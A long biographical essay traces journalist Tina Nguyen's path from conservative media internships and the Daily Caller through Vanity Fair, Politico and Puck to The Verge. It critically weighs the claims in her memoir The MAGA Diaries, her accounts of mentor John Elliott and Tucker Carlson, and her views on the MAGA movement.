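# Tina Nguyen: a journalist's career from conservative media to technology politics in Washington

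## Education and first jobs in conservative media

Tina Nguyen is an American political journalist who writes about the right and, since 2025, about the technology industry's dealings with Washington. She got her start as a student in the conservative movement, the network of think tanks, training programmes, donors and publications that promotes conservative ideas in the United States. She later made a career of reporting on it. *The MAGA Diaries*, her memoir, came out in January 2024. Her main posts:

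- Summer 2009: paid journalism intern through the Institute for Humane Studies, a libertarian organisation at George Mason University in Virginia
- 2011: technology reporter at the Daily Caller, a conservative news site
- Between the Daily Caller and Vanity Fair: associate editor at The Braiser, where she covered restaurants, and editor at Mediaite, where she covered cable news
- About 2015: staff reporter at The Hive, Vanity Fair's politics and media site, for more than four years
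- By January 2021: White House reporter at Politico
- By January 2024: founding partner and national correspondent at Puck
- February 2025: The Verge, as senior reporter in Washington; she launched her newsletter, Regulator, that August

Some of the years above are approximate because Nguyen's short biographies, such as those from The Verge and Entity Academy (both titled *Tina Nguyen*), give job titles but few dates. For example, the 2015 start at Vanity Fair comes from a reader's review of her memoir on Mal Warwick on Books.

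### Republicans, the conservative movement and MAGA

When TIME asked Nguyen in January 2024 why people lump Republicans, conservatives and MAGA together, she distinguished them by what each wants to do with government. She said Republicans use it to carry out policies that they expect to have conservative results. The conservative movement, which she ties to Ronald Reagan, wants government to have a smaller role in people's lives and weaker agencies. MAGA (short for Donald Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", and by extension his populist following) would, in her account, destroy government altogether without caring much how.

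The scheme is Nguyen's own, and it is rough as political science. Reagan was a Republican president, so her first two groups overlap at the top. It also sorts people by attitude, but organisation is what matters in her own story. She described that organisation more clearly to Hari Sreenivasan in Amanpour and Company's *"The MAGA Diaries" Goes Inside Trump's Movement* (2024), as a loose network of interest groups, activists and politicians with "a culture of being conservative for a living". She said the aim was to place conservatives throughout American civic life and wait, for decades if necessary, for the ideas to succeed. A network with that aim needs a supply of young staff, which is why it was interested in an undergraduate who wanted to write.

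By her own chronology, Nguyen was never part of MAGA, because she quit the conservative movement two or three years before Trump announced his 2016 campaign. Sreenivasan nevertheless began by asking how one becomes "a MAGA person", and the publisher's description of her memoir says she was drawn into the early days of what is now MAGA in 2008.

### From Claremont McKenna to the Daily Caller

Nguyen grew up in Boston, the daughter of refugees from Vietnam, and went to private school on a scholarship. She told Amanpour and Company that two things led her into the conservative movement. She had a passion for the Founding Fathers, which she attributes to living among Revolutionary War sites, and her parents could not advise her because they did not know how Americans find jobs or build connections.

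She also followed a boyfriend to college, at Claremont McKenna in southern California. In *Tina Nguyen's Unique Perspective on the American Right*, an interview for the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), Joseph (2024) identifies him as Charles Johnson and says he later became one of the more notorious figures of the alt-right. The interview is sympathetic, as Cameron Joseph attended the same college and says in the piece that Nguyen is a friend.

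Besides Johnson, Claremont McKenna's research institutes attracted her to the college. She told Joseph that one promised to study individual freedom in the modern world and another to preserve the American founding, and that she was amazed to find people doing this for a living. The first was the Henry Salvatori Center, where she became a fellow. Claremont McKenna College's *The Infinite Fringe* (2024), the notice for a talk she gave there, also lists her as news editor of the Claremont Independent, a conservative student magazine, and as an occasional cartoonist and columnist for another campus publication, The Forum. By the time she graduated in 2011, the college had also put her within reach of a conservative jobs email list, which turned out to matter more than her studies, editing experience or bylines.

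In the summer of 2009, during a recession, the Institute for Humane Studies advertised paid journalism internships on the list. The only ideological condition, as she remembers it, was that applicants be "liberty-minded". She applied and got one. In King's *'The MAGA Diaries' dives deep into conservative movement ideology*, she said this was the reason she ended up inside the movement at all, and that part of the institute's money came from the Koch brothers, industrialists who financed many libertarian causes. She told TIME that somebody threw her a thousand dollars to work on some projects.

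The paid internship included seminars, where interns met students with the same interests and discussed, for example, whether the health-care legislation that became the Affordable Care Act was an attack on the free market, and why the press was not reporting it that way. That September the institute invited Nguyen into its mentorship programme. She recalled on Amanpour and Company that its head told her he would be her mentor, help with her résumé, introduce her to people and get her jobs.

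John Elliott directed the institute's journalism programme, and his job was to find her the next job and the one after that. Many internships end with a reference letter, so for a student without family connections his offer was probably worth more than the stipend. Nobody seems to have required much belief from her in exchange. Mal Warwick on Books quotes her statement in the memoir that she "never became a true believer". The claim was convenient to make in 2024, but it fits a recruiting pipeline in which a nineteen- or twenty-year-old needed only to lean conservative and attend some seminars.

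Elliott then helped her into the Daily Caller, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The MAGA Diaries* (2023). Tucker Carlson, later the most-watched host on Fox News, had co-founded the site and ran it. Nguyen (2024), in *Tucker in the Rye*, an excerpt from the memoir, describes her interview with him in 2011, just out of college. His office had Persian rugs, fly-fishing rods and overflowing bookcases, and looked to her like a headmaster's study dropped into a bleak office block. He hired her "sans any experience" as a tech reporter. (She had edited a student magazine and done an internship, so she presumably means professional experience.)

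Carlson was a model for Nguyen as well as her employer. He had written long features for Esquire, The New Republic and The Weekly Standard, the kind of work she wanted to do. He had once told a hostile conservative audience that the right needed its own paper as serious about accuracy as The New York Times, and he had raised $3 million from a wealthy investor to start the Caller. But Nguyen recalls that slide shows of models in bikinis drew more readers there than deeply reported stories about the Obama administration, so the editors ran more slide shows. She also recalls enjoying herself enormously. The newsroom was fratty and close, and its members liked annoying Obama officials and thought their right-leaning outlook would lead them to stories that other reporters missed.

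Nguyen says she and her colleagues did not realize at the time that having worked at an openly right-leaning outlet would, with very few exceptions, keep a reporter from being taken seriously elsewhere. Her colleague Matt Lewis called the result the conservative media ghetto. The pipeline was very effective at getting young writers their first jobs in journalism, but much less so at helping them move to outlets outside the movement.

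Nguyen told Joseph that the Daily Caller fired her from her first job, but she did not give the reason or the date. She was interviewing for other work by December 2011, which suggests the job lasted months, though she may have started looking while still employed. Carlson, whom she describes as "a really nice person" in this episode, then recommended her for her next job. She credits that recommendation with getting her to New York and, eventually, to Vanity Fair.

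It is less clear whether she worked for other conservative outlets. Joseph refers to "a slew of right-wing publications" without listing them. The interviewer for TIME mentions a stint in the orbit of Stephen Bannon, later Trump's chief strategist, without naming an employer or year, and Nguyen neither corrects nor expands on this in her reply. The Kirkus review of *The MAGA Diaries* describes her moving after college "from think tank to foundation to fellowship" before she landed in journalism, which is hard to reconcile with an interview at the Daily Caller fresh out of college. The Daily Caller is the only professional conservative publication that these sources both name as her employer and date.

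### John Elliott and the "Morning Hate" emails

Years after Nguyen had moved on, her old mentor was in the news. On Thursday 29 August 2019, Hannah Gais published messages she had obtained from a private email group called "Morning Hate" in a Splinter News article, "Leaked Emails Show How White Nationalists Have Infiltrated Conservative Media". A MetaFilter user linked to the article that afternoon in the thread *Antebellum Reasoning* (2019), and the Star Tribune's *Bloomington think tank parts ways with academic over racist e-mails* (2019), published that Saturday, also dates the article to Thursday.

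Gais reported that the group began to form on 13 October 2015, when Elliott emailed several former mentees to arrange meetings, which he called "hateups", to talk about racism. Members used code words for slurs and referred to Adolf Hitler as "our good friend". According to The National Memo's *Leaked E-Mails Show Links Between Racist Networks And 'Mainstream' Conservatives*, she found that Elliott was the most prolific and best-connected participant and had long placed young libertarian and conservative journalists in internships. Another participant had worked at the Daily Caller and, Gais wrote, used his position to get extremist views onto the site.

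By then Elliott was running internships at the Charlemagne Institute, a conservative non-profit in Minnesota. The institute parted ways with him the day after the article appeared, and its chief executive told the Star Tribune that the staff felt disgusted and betrayed. Elliott apologised in a statement to Splinter. He said he had meant some of the remarks as jokes and that he rejected "the concept of 'white nationalism'".

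Nguyen says that she and many others who came through the programme knew nothing of this until the news broke. She told TIME that Elliott needed only one or two of them, and that "he found them and he cultivated them". The leaked emails give that a fair amount of support. In one of them, the Star Tribune reported, Elliott described recruiting a former Institute for Humane Studies intern into the group. Only Nguyen's own word supports her claim of ignorance, but it is easy to believe, because Elliott's colleagues in Minnesota said that he had never aired such views to them either. She also told Joseph that Elliott had always held these views. The emails cannot establish that, because they run from 2015 to 2018 and he took her on in 2009.

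The dates also rule out the discovery about Elliott as a reason Nguyen left the movement. TIME's introduction to the interview says the discovery crushed her faith in the cause and helped push her into food writing, for which she received a James Beard Foundation nomination in 2014. But the group did not exist until 2015, and nobody outside it read the emails until 2019. Nguyen herself says further down the same page that she was unaware "until all this news came out". Publishers Weekly correctly reports that she had already left the movement and was writing about politics for Vanity Fair when the news distanced her from it further. *Live From the Dumpster Fire* (2018), Claremont McKenna College's notice for an earlier talk, confirms that she was at Vanity Fair by September 2018, eleven months before Gais's article.

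### Why and when she left

Nguyen herself gives a professional reason. She told Amanpour and Company that people in the movement had broken a "covenant" with her by promising her a life in journalism, then wanting attacks on Democrats when she tried to practise it. She said that as she left college, Elliott had begun connecting her with groups that cared less and less about journalism. According to Nguyen, they wanted copy that left out context to make a partisan point and, in some cases, outright lies.

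Nguyen gives the example of a job interview in December 2011 with what she calls the Franklin Institute. She very likely means the Franklin Center for Government and Public Integrity, which paid for reporters in state capitals; the Franklin Institute is a science museum in Philadelphia. The group wanted a stringer in Madison, Wisconsin, and she liked the idea until the interviewers asked her to find damaging information about teachers' unions. Scott Walker, the state's Republican governor, was then in a bitter fight with those unions, and she decided she could not do it.

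Sreenivasan put it to her that conservatives make the same complaint about the liberal press, that its reporters arrive with an agenda. Nguyen answered that a reporter who grows up with a certain outlook and then earns a job at a newspaper differs from one whom a well-funded movement places in the media to insert its ideas while posing as a journalist. The distinction is reasonable, but her example does not clearly fit it. Newspapers often assign reporters to investigate unions. The Madison job would be improper if the employer had decided beforehand, for political reasons, who was at fault, and the only evidence of that is her recollection of the interview. Publishers Weekly reports a broader charge from the memoir, that many conservative publications were public-relations outfits in disguise and that the foundations behind them pressed her and others to slant their work. In her interviews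 with TIME, CJR and Amanpour and Company, she does not identify a published story that anyone made her slant.

Nguyen gave up on her employers in conservative media but kept much of the outlook that had taken her to the Salvatori Center. She told Sreenivasan that she still liked the Founding Fathers and believed in the American ideal, and when TIME asked about her politics, she described herself as "a quasi-libertarian, circa a much more innocent time in the country".

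Sources disagree about when Nguyen left conservative media. She told TIME that she was lucky enough to get out in 2012. Joseph's interview gives the year as 2013, but in square brackets, so it is an editorial insertion and may not be her own word. Publishers Weekly says she drifted away after 2013. Mal Warwick on Books extends her time on the right to 2015, which is correct only if her years at Mediaite and The Braiser count as movement jobs, and there is little reason to count them. The gap between 2012 and 2013 most likely exists because she left through a dismissal, a job she did not want and a gradual loss of contact, rather than a resignation with a clear date. Either year fits her point to Joseph that she was out well before Trump's rise forced her former colleagues to choose sides.

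Carlson's recommendation had helped her get to New York. The job that brought her back to politics, at Vanity Fair, came after she deleted half her résumé and sent a cold email, according to *CMC alumna talks partisanship, journalism, and Trump era at Athenaeum*, a report on her 2018 talk in the student newspaper The Student Life.

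## Reporting on the right for Vanity Fair, Politico and Puck

### The Braiser and Mediaite

Nguyen's first jobs outside the conservative movement had little to do with it. She was nominated for a James Beard Award, one of the main American prizes for cooking and food writing, for her work at The Braiser. TIME calls this work a break from the political fight. At Mediaite, she edited cable news coverage, which must have exposed her to Fox News and its hosts again most days. Her colleague Andrew Kirell had also come to Mediaite from libertarian journalism, and he later became an editor at The Daily Beast.

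### Vanity Fair and the Trump Grill review

At The Hive, Nguyen covered national politics and the rise of Trump. Her article from those years that drew the most attention was probably a review of Trump Grill, the steakhouse in the lobby of Trump Tower in Manhattan. She ate lunch there in December 2016, about five weeks before Trump's first inauguration, and Vanity Fair published the review under the headline "Trump Grill could be the worst restaurant in America". NBC DFW's *Trump Attacks Vanity Fair After 'Worst Restaurant in America' Review* quotes her on the dumplings ("flaccid, gray"), the steak ("overcooked and mealy") and paintings that seemed to come from a discount home store. She made the review's political point by describing both the restaurant and its owner as "a cheap version of rich".

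At about five o'clock the next morning, Thursday 15 December, Trump tweeted that Vanity Fair's numbers were poor and that its editor, Graydon Carter, had no talent and "will be out!" KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, pointed out that he did not mention the review. He also already had reason to attack Carter, who had coined the phrase "short-fingered vulgarian" for him at Spy magazine decades earlier, and he had insulted Carter's restaurant on Twitter in 2013. But the timing makes it very likely that the review prompted the tweet.

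Vanity Fair's publisher, Condé Nast, told the German broadcaster DW that the magazine sold about 13,000 subscriptions within 24 hours of the tweet, the most Condé Nast had ever sold in a day. The company also said the review had received a million unique views since the tweet. Vanity Fair put a banner on its website calling itself the magazine Trump didn't want people to read.

Nguyen was less comfortable. She told CJR she had worried that someone would dox her, publishing her private details so that others could harass her. Vanity Fair's public-relations staff watched for anyone posting her address or phone number, and by the time of the interview she had not received the threats she feared. She thought the congratulations excessive for a person with "strong opinions about burgers and eating eyeballs". She had a point, since the review required a lunch and some practice at writing about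 restaurants, but no sources on the right or knowledge of the conservative movement.

### Politico and 6 January 2021

Nguyen worked at Politico only briefly. If she joined Vanity Fair in about 2015 and stayed more than four years, she moved to Politico in 2019 or 2020, and she had left by September 2021. As a White House reporter, she covered both the administration and the MAGA movement, which by then overlapped considerably. Her time there included only the last part of Trump's first term.

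After Trump lost the 2020 election, Nguyen published her best-documented Politico article, "MAGA leaders call for the troops to keep Trump in office". It reported growing demands that he invoke the Insurrection Act, which lets a president deploy the military inside the United States. On Amanpour and Company, Hari Sreenivasan asked her what her editors had made of the article after the attack on the Capitol. She said she had for some time been pitching stories about Trump supporters coming to Washington who were willing to use violence and thought they had a right to take up arms if someone was stealing the government. By her account, editors admitted afterwards that she had been right but still found her reporting too far outside their experience to accept.

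Nguyen did not name the editors or the stories they turned down, and Politico did publish her article about the troops. That article did not quite predict what happened. The people she wrote about wanted Trump to use the army, but on 6 January 2021 a crowd of civilians broke into the Capitol while Congress was certifying his defeat. Still, Nguyen had seen early how far some of Trump's supporters were prepared to go to keep him in office, which many political reporters had not.

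She was at the Capitol that day because she had pitched a story about people who had come to harass lawmakers on their way into the building. She recalled that the crowd was not especially frenzied. People sincerely believed that the Capitol belonged to them and that the police should let them through the barriers to tell lawmakers to their faces what to do. She also met a Proud Boy, a member of a far-right group known for street fighting, for the first time, and he hinted that his people had a plan for the day. She told this to Sreenivasan three years later, and a remark like that seems more ominous when one knows how the day ended. But her description of the crowd is useful because it is undramatic. It also agrees with *I Had a Front-Row Seat When 'Stop the Steal' Became a Riot*, the excerpt from her memoir that The Daily Beast ran in January 2024, whose summary describes the protesters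 turning into rioters slowly and then all at once.

### Puck

Puck is a subscription news company that launched its website in September 2021 to cover Silicon Valley, Hollywood, Washington and Wall Street. Its co-founder and editor-in-chief, Jon Kelly, had started out in magazines under Carter. Nguyen was a founding partner. Bloomberg's *A New Media Startup Treats Reporters Like Social Media Influencers* reported that each founding partner owned part of the business and received a bonus based on the subscriptions and advertising they brought in. Readers paid $100 a year for the newsletters and articles, or $250 to also get conference calls with the writers and invitations to events. The chief executive told Bloomberg that the company belonged to its writers. Bloomberg's reporter was unconvinced, because Puck would not disclose the size of the writers' share and had raised about $7 million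 from outside investors.

The same article lists Nguyen among Puck's "contributors", separately from the founding partners. This was probably loose wording, because Baratunde Thurston, another listed contributor, talks in the article about having some ownership, and Nguyen's later biographies consistently call her a founding partner. The value of her stake is not public.

The bonus matters more than the title for judging her work. Kelly wanted Puck to have credibility with newsmakers, and it sold its newsletters to people in or near power. A writer who could get prominent figures on the right to take her calls was therefore valuable to Puck. Beat reporters everywhere have some incentive to keep their sources talking, and Puck's contract gave Nguyen a financial one.

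Nguyen's essay in the collection that introduced Puck was about covering Republican politics "in the post-Trump era" (Nguyen, Ioffe and colleagues, 2021). But much of her later work there was about people preparing for Trump's return. In early 2024 she told Amanpour and Company that she had recently written about a Trump administration in waiting, whose staff planned to remove, from the first day, officials who had obstructed him the first time. She told TIME that two think tanks were competing to supply that staff: the Heritage Foundation, a long-established conservative institution, through its Project 2025, and the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials had set up as a MAGA answer to Heritage. Trump won that November and began removing officials within days of taking office.

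Her background suited her to this kind of story. A reporter who has been through the recruiting pipeline knows that think tanks train and place people as well as write papers, and will look for the list of names behind a policy programme. She also repeatedly told interviewers that mainstream reporters refused to believe how many voters from ethnic minorities were moving towards Trump. Drawing partly on her own family's history, she argued that families who had fled socialist governments heard talk of socialism very differently from white liberals. Trump did gain among Hispanic, Black and Asian voters in 2024, although her explanation fits Cuban, Venezuelan and Vietnamese Americans much better than others in those groups.

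Nguyen left Puck for The Verge in February 2025. Roush (2025), in *The Verge hires Nguyen as a senior reporter*, describes her beat at Puck as the evolution of the MAGA political ecosystem.

### Predicting what Tucker Carlson would do

Nguyen's favourite example of what she knew and others didn't concerns Carlson, her first boss in Washington. Fox News dismissed him on Monday 24 April 2023, less than a week after agreeing to pay $787.5 million to settle a defamation suit by Dominion Voting Systems. Nguyen found out from a New York Times alert in her allergy doctor's car park. She texted Carlson "BRO" and "WHAT", but he did not reply.

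She told Joseph that when she began reporting on what he would do next, everyone she spoke to "from the mainstream side" expected him to act defiant to negotiate a better exit package. She was sure he would instead give up $40 million to break the noncompete clause in his contract, because he could not stand to be silent through the 2024 election. She based this on his character, saying he would rather stream from a basement on a bad phone than have a Fox executive tell him what to do.

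The outcome was consistent with this. On 9 May Carlson announced that he was taking his show to Twitter. According to Fortune (2023), Nguyen's Puck colleague Dylan Byers reported that the move meant forgoing at least $25 million. Fox sent Carlson a cease-and-desist letter in June. Three years later he was still independent, and in the CJR interview *'All I Have Is the Power to Talk and Be Heard'* he talked of founding a political party.

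Her numbers are a little off, or at least hard to match with other reports. Next TV's *Tucker Carlson Announces New Twitter Show* reports that his contract ran until 2025, and a CJR newsletter from the week of the firing put his pay at $20 million a year. The rest of the contract would then have been worth between $34 million and $54 million, depending on the month it ended, so $40 million is a plausible figure for all he stood to lose. In the printed interview, though, she says the noncompete would silence him "for two years past the end of the 2024 election", which would mean until late 2026. She may well have said "two years, past the end of the election", and the comma was left out.

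The prediction is harder to verify. She described it to Joseph in January 2024, eight months after the outcome was known. Neither that interview nor the excerpt from her memoir in Puck cites an article from the spring of 2023 in which she made it. In the excerpt, Nguyen recalls spending those days trying to learn why Fox had fired Carlson and getting thin, inconsistent answers. When he posted his first video from Maine, she ran to a coffee shop to message sources. She does not mention having known what he would do. Her account may still be true, since reporters form many opinions they never print, but it is a recollection rather than a published forecast.

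Her mainstream contacts were also less wrong than she makes them sound. According to AlterNet's *'Treasure trove of secrets'*, The Daily Beast reported on 22 May that talks between Carlson's lawyers and Fox had stalled, and that he and his loyalists were now running a pressure campaign to get him out of the noncompete. So Carlson was bargaining for permission to speak, and using defiance as leverage.

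Other people also expected him to go it alone. On the day of the firing, Megyn Kelly, a former Fox host with no inside information, said on her podcast, "I predict Tucker goes independent", as quoted in The Week's *What Tucker Carlson's departure means for Fox News*. The CJR newsletter said he could thrive independently and that Fox paying off his contract would help. Nguyen did better on this last point, if she remembers correctly, because she expected him to walk away from the money. She could judge that because she had worked for him, which is an advantage in covering Carlson but doesn't say much about how well she would predict anyone else on the right.

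### Covering former friends and employers

In her memoir Nguyen calls her position "a very weird gray zone". When Joseph asked her to explain the phrase, she said it was about loyalty and gratitude. The libertarian and conservative networks had given her a career and an understanding of the right that few mainstream reporters have, and writing about them made her feel that she was betraying her college friends, her mentors and people who had done her big favours. She said it must be far worse for those still inside who were unhappy but feared that leaving would throw away twenty or thirty years of their lives.

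She handles this by explaining the movement without advocating for it. "I'm not an advocate for the people I report on," she said. She tells sources and readers that she does not share the movement's beliefs but understands them better than a historian or another outsider would. It annoys her when people respond to her reporting by arguing that her subjects are wrong, as though she had been defending them.

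Most readers would accept the distinction in principle. In practice, affection is more likely to influence a reporter's small choices, such as whether to ask a second question or which of several motives to believe, than to turn the reporter into an open advocate. Disclosure helps, and Nguyen discloses a great deal, including that she once dreamed of being Carlson. She told Joseph that reporters without her history should read the right's own blogs and commentators at length and ask why people believe these things. If that works, reporters who owe the movement nothing can acquire much of her expertise, which is reassuring in a way she may not have intended.

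Her telephone interview with Carlson in the summer of 2022 shows the benefits and drawbacks of the arrangement. He had recently appeared at a public event with Ben Smith, the editor of Semafor, who challenged him about popularising the language of replacement theory, the idea that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. Carlson called Smith a propagandist and laughed. Nguyen thought Smith's question was too broad and seemed designed to provoke, so she asked Carlson what he thought a white nationalist was. He said he had no idea, then gave a serviceable definition (people who want an all-white country and would expel everyone else) and said his own racial views were those of Dr. Seuss. He added that he had a right to want Western civilisation to continue. She got a much longer answer than Smith had. In the published excerpt, however, she remarks that the comment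 about Western civilisation made things "more complicated" and moves on to his feuds and reading habits, without asking the obvious next question of whom he thought it needed protecting from.

Nguyen attributes the change in Carlson partly to the medium and partly to the hostility he faced. As a magazine writer, he was drawn to the strangest parts of American life and would happily have interviewed conspiracy theorists and eugenicists to understand how they thought. She thinks this curiosity comes across very differently on Fox News. Progressive groups and his former peers in journalism attacked him for what he said on television, and she thinks their anger "drove him into being more MAGA". She admitted to Joseph that this might sound "hand-wavy and excuse-y" to readers of CJR, but insisted that she was not doing Carlson a favour, because she had watched the same thing happen to many others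 in the movement.

This explanation is too generous, mainly because it starts too late. Criticism can explain why Carlson dug in, but his critics were reacting to broadcasts he had already made. Curiosity about extremists also does not explain why he adopted their arguments. The Southern Poverty Law Center, an advocacy group that tracks extremism and is critical of Carlson, charges in its profile *Tucker Carlson* that he obsessively portrayed white men as victims and often echoed talking points from extremist corners of the internet. Nguyen similarly writes in her excerpt that his politics came to resemble what she had read on white nationalist forums. In the same paragraph, she writes that his programme was breaking cable news records in the summer of 2020. Ratings are a far stronger incentive than resentment, and Confessore (2022) put that incentive in his title, *How Tucker Carlson Stoked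 White Fear to Conquer Cable*. Just before giving her explanation, Nguyen had told Joseph that it all boiled down to incentive, but she did not mention the ratings.

She is also harder on the other two men Joseph asked about, Johnson and Elliott. In her account, they had always held their views, while Carlson, who had given her a recommendation, was changed by circumstances. She may be right about all three, but one would expect the same account if gratitude were influencing her judgement.

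Carlson gave up at least $25 million in May 2023 to keep talking, which supports Nguyen's view that he was not merely a salesman who said whatever paid best. It does not show when he came to believe what he was saying, and her own evidence on that is thin. Asked whether his nationalism was authentic, she answered "Absolutely" and then talked about how much he hated having a boss.

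## The memoir The MAGA Diaries

One Signal, an imprint of Simon & Schuster's Atria, published *The MAGA Diaries* on 16 January 2024, the day after Trump won the Iowa caucuses. The hardback's thirteen chapters begin with Nguyen's arrival at Claremont McKenna and are followed by an epilogue about Carlson. In the opening lines, reproduced on LibraryThing, she says that there are hundreds if not thousands of books about the Republican Party, the conservative movement and Trump, and that this "is not one of those books". She told King the book was a coming-of-age memoir, something like *The Devil Wears Prada* but about the rise of authoritarianism.

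The hardback's subtitle was "My Surreal Adventures Inside the Right-Wing (And How I Got Out)". The library e-book supplier OverDrive lists a subtitle that begins "My Surreal Journey into the Heart of the Alt-Right", probably an early working version left in its catalogue. Simon & Schuster gives the paperback, dated 7 January 2025, the subtitle "Life Among the Fanatics, Extremists, and True Believers that Created the Modern Right".

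The change almost certainly came with the paperback. The German bookseller Schweitzer gives the new subtitle for an e-book dated January 2024, but publishers often update e-book listings without changing the original date. The old subtitle also still appears in places, including Massive Bookshop's listing for the paperback. Simon & Schuster does not explain the change on its page. The likeliest reason is commercial, because the paperback came out thirteen days before Trump's second inauguration, when readers had more reason to care who had created the modern right than how one reporter left it. The publisher also dropped the words "well before Trump", which it had used in the hardback's description to say when she left.

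### A career structure built over decades

Nguyen mainly argues that the right attracts and keeps people by giving them careers. Over several decades it built a system in which a student can find a stipend, friends, a mentor and a job. She told TIME that after enough years, the movement becomes "your livelihood, your identity, your social circle, your reason for existence". A forty-year-old who objects to its direction risks losing all of that at once.

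Other people's careers fit the pattern. Matthew Continetti, a conservative journalist, interned at National Review while in college, married the daughter of the Weekly Standard's editor and launched the Washington Free Beacon with a hedge-fund billionaire's backing. The New Republic's review of his history of the right quotes him as saying of the conservative movement, "It has been my life." The recruiting also goes back as far as Nguyen says. *The Patriotic Glamor of Short Hair, Brooks Brothers Suits, and West Civ*, The Common Reader's review of Lauren Lassabe Shepherd's book on conservative students in the late 1960s, describes College Republican leaders challenging chapters to recruit 10 per cent of their student bodies.

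Nguyen is less reliable on dates. She told TIME that conservatives had been building these networks since "the Goldwater-era Leadership Institute", and that Mitch McConnell, the longtime Republican leader in the Senate, came out of it. But the institute was founded in 1979, according to *Where Conservative Leaders are Made*, 15 years after Barry Goldwater's 1964 presidential campaign. Nguyen also told King that McConnell's career began in the 1960s, before the institute existed. Young Americans for Freedom would have been a better example, since William F. Buckley Jr. organised it in 1960, according to Washington Monthly's *The Unraveling Right* (2026).

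When TIME asked who pays for all this, Nguyen said that the Koch network was losing influence because libertarian money does little to move populist voters. She expected funders to make tiny payments to networks of online influencers instead of giant donations to think tanks. If she is right, her memoir is a better guide to how the right's current senior staff built their careers than to how the right recruits students now.

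### The comparison with Democrats

Nguyen had assumed that politics normally worked this way. She learned otherwise at a meeting with Democratic leaders in 2015, about the time she joined Vanity Fair. She attributes the difference to progressives' impatience. She told TIME that progressive leaders want change immediately, and that a woman in Nebraska had complained to her that they were obsessed with finding "the shiny new thing" nationally. Publishers Weekly reports a similar complaint in the memoir about progressive donors who want "instant gratification". The review on Mal Warwick on Books says progressives have nothing like the Wednesday Meeting, where the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist gathers more than 150 officials and activists every week.

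Strictly speaking, the left did have an equivalent of the training programmes in the New Leaders Council, which shares its name with the memoir's seventh chapter and had been training young progressives since 2005. According to the Center for American Women and Politics at Rutgers University, it offered ten days of training over five months in 19 cities, and gave its fellows career mentors and an alumni network. The fellows also agreed to raise money for the next class, whereas the Institute for Humane Studies had paid Nguyen and then looked for jobs for her. Iowa Starting Line's *New Leaders Council Trains Next Crop of Progressive Activists*, about a class of 17 fellows in Des Moines, concedes that Republicans and their allies had done better at cultivating young activists.

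Distrust of liberal institutions offers a simpler explanation than impatience. Nguyen told Amanpour and Company that campus conservatism always rests on the belief that these institutions are pushing their worldview on students. People who think universities and newspapers are against them have good reason to build their own way into journalism. A liberal student who wanted to be a reporter in 2009 could apply to the newspapers and did not need a political movement to find her an internship.

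Democrats still feel they are behind. Ken Martin, the chair of the Democratic National Committee, has been planning a counterpart to the student organisation that Charlie Kirk co-founded in 2012, according to the Washington Examiner's *The DNC thinks it can build a left-wing Turning Point USA*. The Examiner, a conservative outlet, thinks he will fail.

### Why people stayed when the movement turned to Trump

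Nguyen said on Amanpour and Company that the conservative movement "did not have an immune system against populism". Its leaders supported free markets and religious rights, opposed abortion, and assumed that Republican voters agreed. When Trump showed that many voters wanted populism, the leaders could defend an unpopular position or follow the voters. People who left over Trump lost their friends and jobs, she said, and she had not seen this happen among progressives. Many of those who stayed did so reluctantly, then found that they enjoyed parts of it.

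*The MAGA Diaries* is a good account of people who work in politics for a living, but it doesn't explain why voters preferred Trump. Nguyen told King that organisation, rather than ideology, makes Trumpism a motivating force in America. That is hard to reconcile with her own account, in which voters moved toward Trump first and the movement had to follow them.

Her own exit is a weak test of the argument. It fits because she had spent three or four years inside and had little to lose. But the Daily Caller had dismissed her, her former boss helped her find work, and nobody was yet asking her to choose for or against Trump. She told TIME she does not know what she would have done if she had still been there when Trump arrived. David Frum, a former speechwriter for George W. Bush, had more at stake. According to Kirkus, he told Nguyen that one of his articles had been "my suicide note to the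 GOP".

Some of those who broke with Trump did quite well afterwards. Tim Miller, a former Republican operative, wrote a bestseller, and Alyssa Farah, who had worked in Trump's White House, became a co-host of the talk show The View. Both endorsed Nguyen's book. Nguyen described to Joseph an "ex-Republican-industrial complex". It had jobs for people who could write or appear on television, and probably far fewer for policy analysts or county organisers.

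Historians of the right suggest another reason why so many stayed. *When the Radical Becomes Ordinary* (Burtin, 2025) begins with a 2017 essay by Rick Perlstein, who explained that he and his fellow historians of conservatism had failed to anticipate Trump's election because they had concentrated on respectable figures such as Buckley and played down the movement's conspiratorial and hateful elements. If those elements were strong all along, many conservatives stayed because they liked what Trump offered, and what they would have lost by leaving explains less. Nguyen's picture of a free-market movement caught off guard by populism is close to the account Perlstein came to regret. Her material on Elliott and Johnson, who she thinks had always held their opinions, fits his revised view better.

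### The road trip after 6 January

After the attack on the Capitol, Nguyen went on a road trip to understand the country better. In the memoir she compares herself to Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s and wrote *Democracy in America*. She stopped at the Patriot Church in rural Washington State. She told TIME that everybody she talked to was terrified and no longer knew what was true, and that people kept asking whether she could report the truth. She came away thinking that Americans were frightened and craved stability, and "that there can be trust in the media".

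Her conclusion about fear is easier to accept than the one about trust. The Patriot Church had only about 350 members on four campuses in three states when Michigan Public (2022) carried a report on it. Its minister, Ken Peters, was also one of the few leaders of MAGA churches who welcomed journalists. People willing to talk to a reporter in such a place probably trust reporters more than their neighbours do. They also asked a visiting journalist to report the truth, which suggests they thought other journalists weren't doing so.

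The trip took her beyond the political professionals who fill much of the book. In a passage that LibraryThing quotes, she admits she had been certain she knew how the movement worked, but had "rarely, if ever, seen how it had impacted everyone outside of my world".

### Whether MAGA will outlast Trump

TIME asked Nguyen in January 2024 whether people would still be talking about MAGA in fifty or sixty years. She said the movement would not survive Trump unless he designated a successor by direct order, which she did not expect him to do.

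As of late 2026, it is too early to say whether she was right, because Trump is still president. In August 2025 he stopped well short of giving an order, telling reporters that Vice President JD Vance was "most likely" his heir apparent but that it was too early to talk about it.

The movement has been quarrelling. In January 2026 Washington Monthly described infighting on the right in the months after Kirk's assassination, when Ted Cruz, Ben Shapiro and writers at National Review were alarmed about antisemites in their ranks. The same month Marjorie Taylor Greene, once among Trump's loudest supporters in Congress, condemned the American raid on Caracas to arrest Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michigan Public (2026) reported that she called it exactly the kind of foreign intervention that Trump and the MAGA movement had campaigned against.

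These disputes fit Nguyen's view that only Trump can hold the movement together. But Greene's objection also weakens that view somewhat, because she used MAGA's principles to argue against Trump himself. A movement whose members can do that might continue without his instructions.

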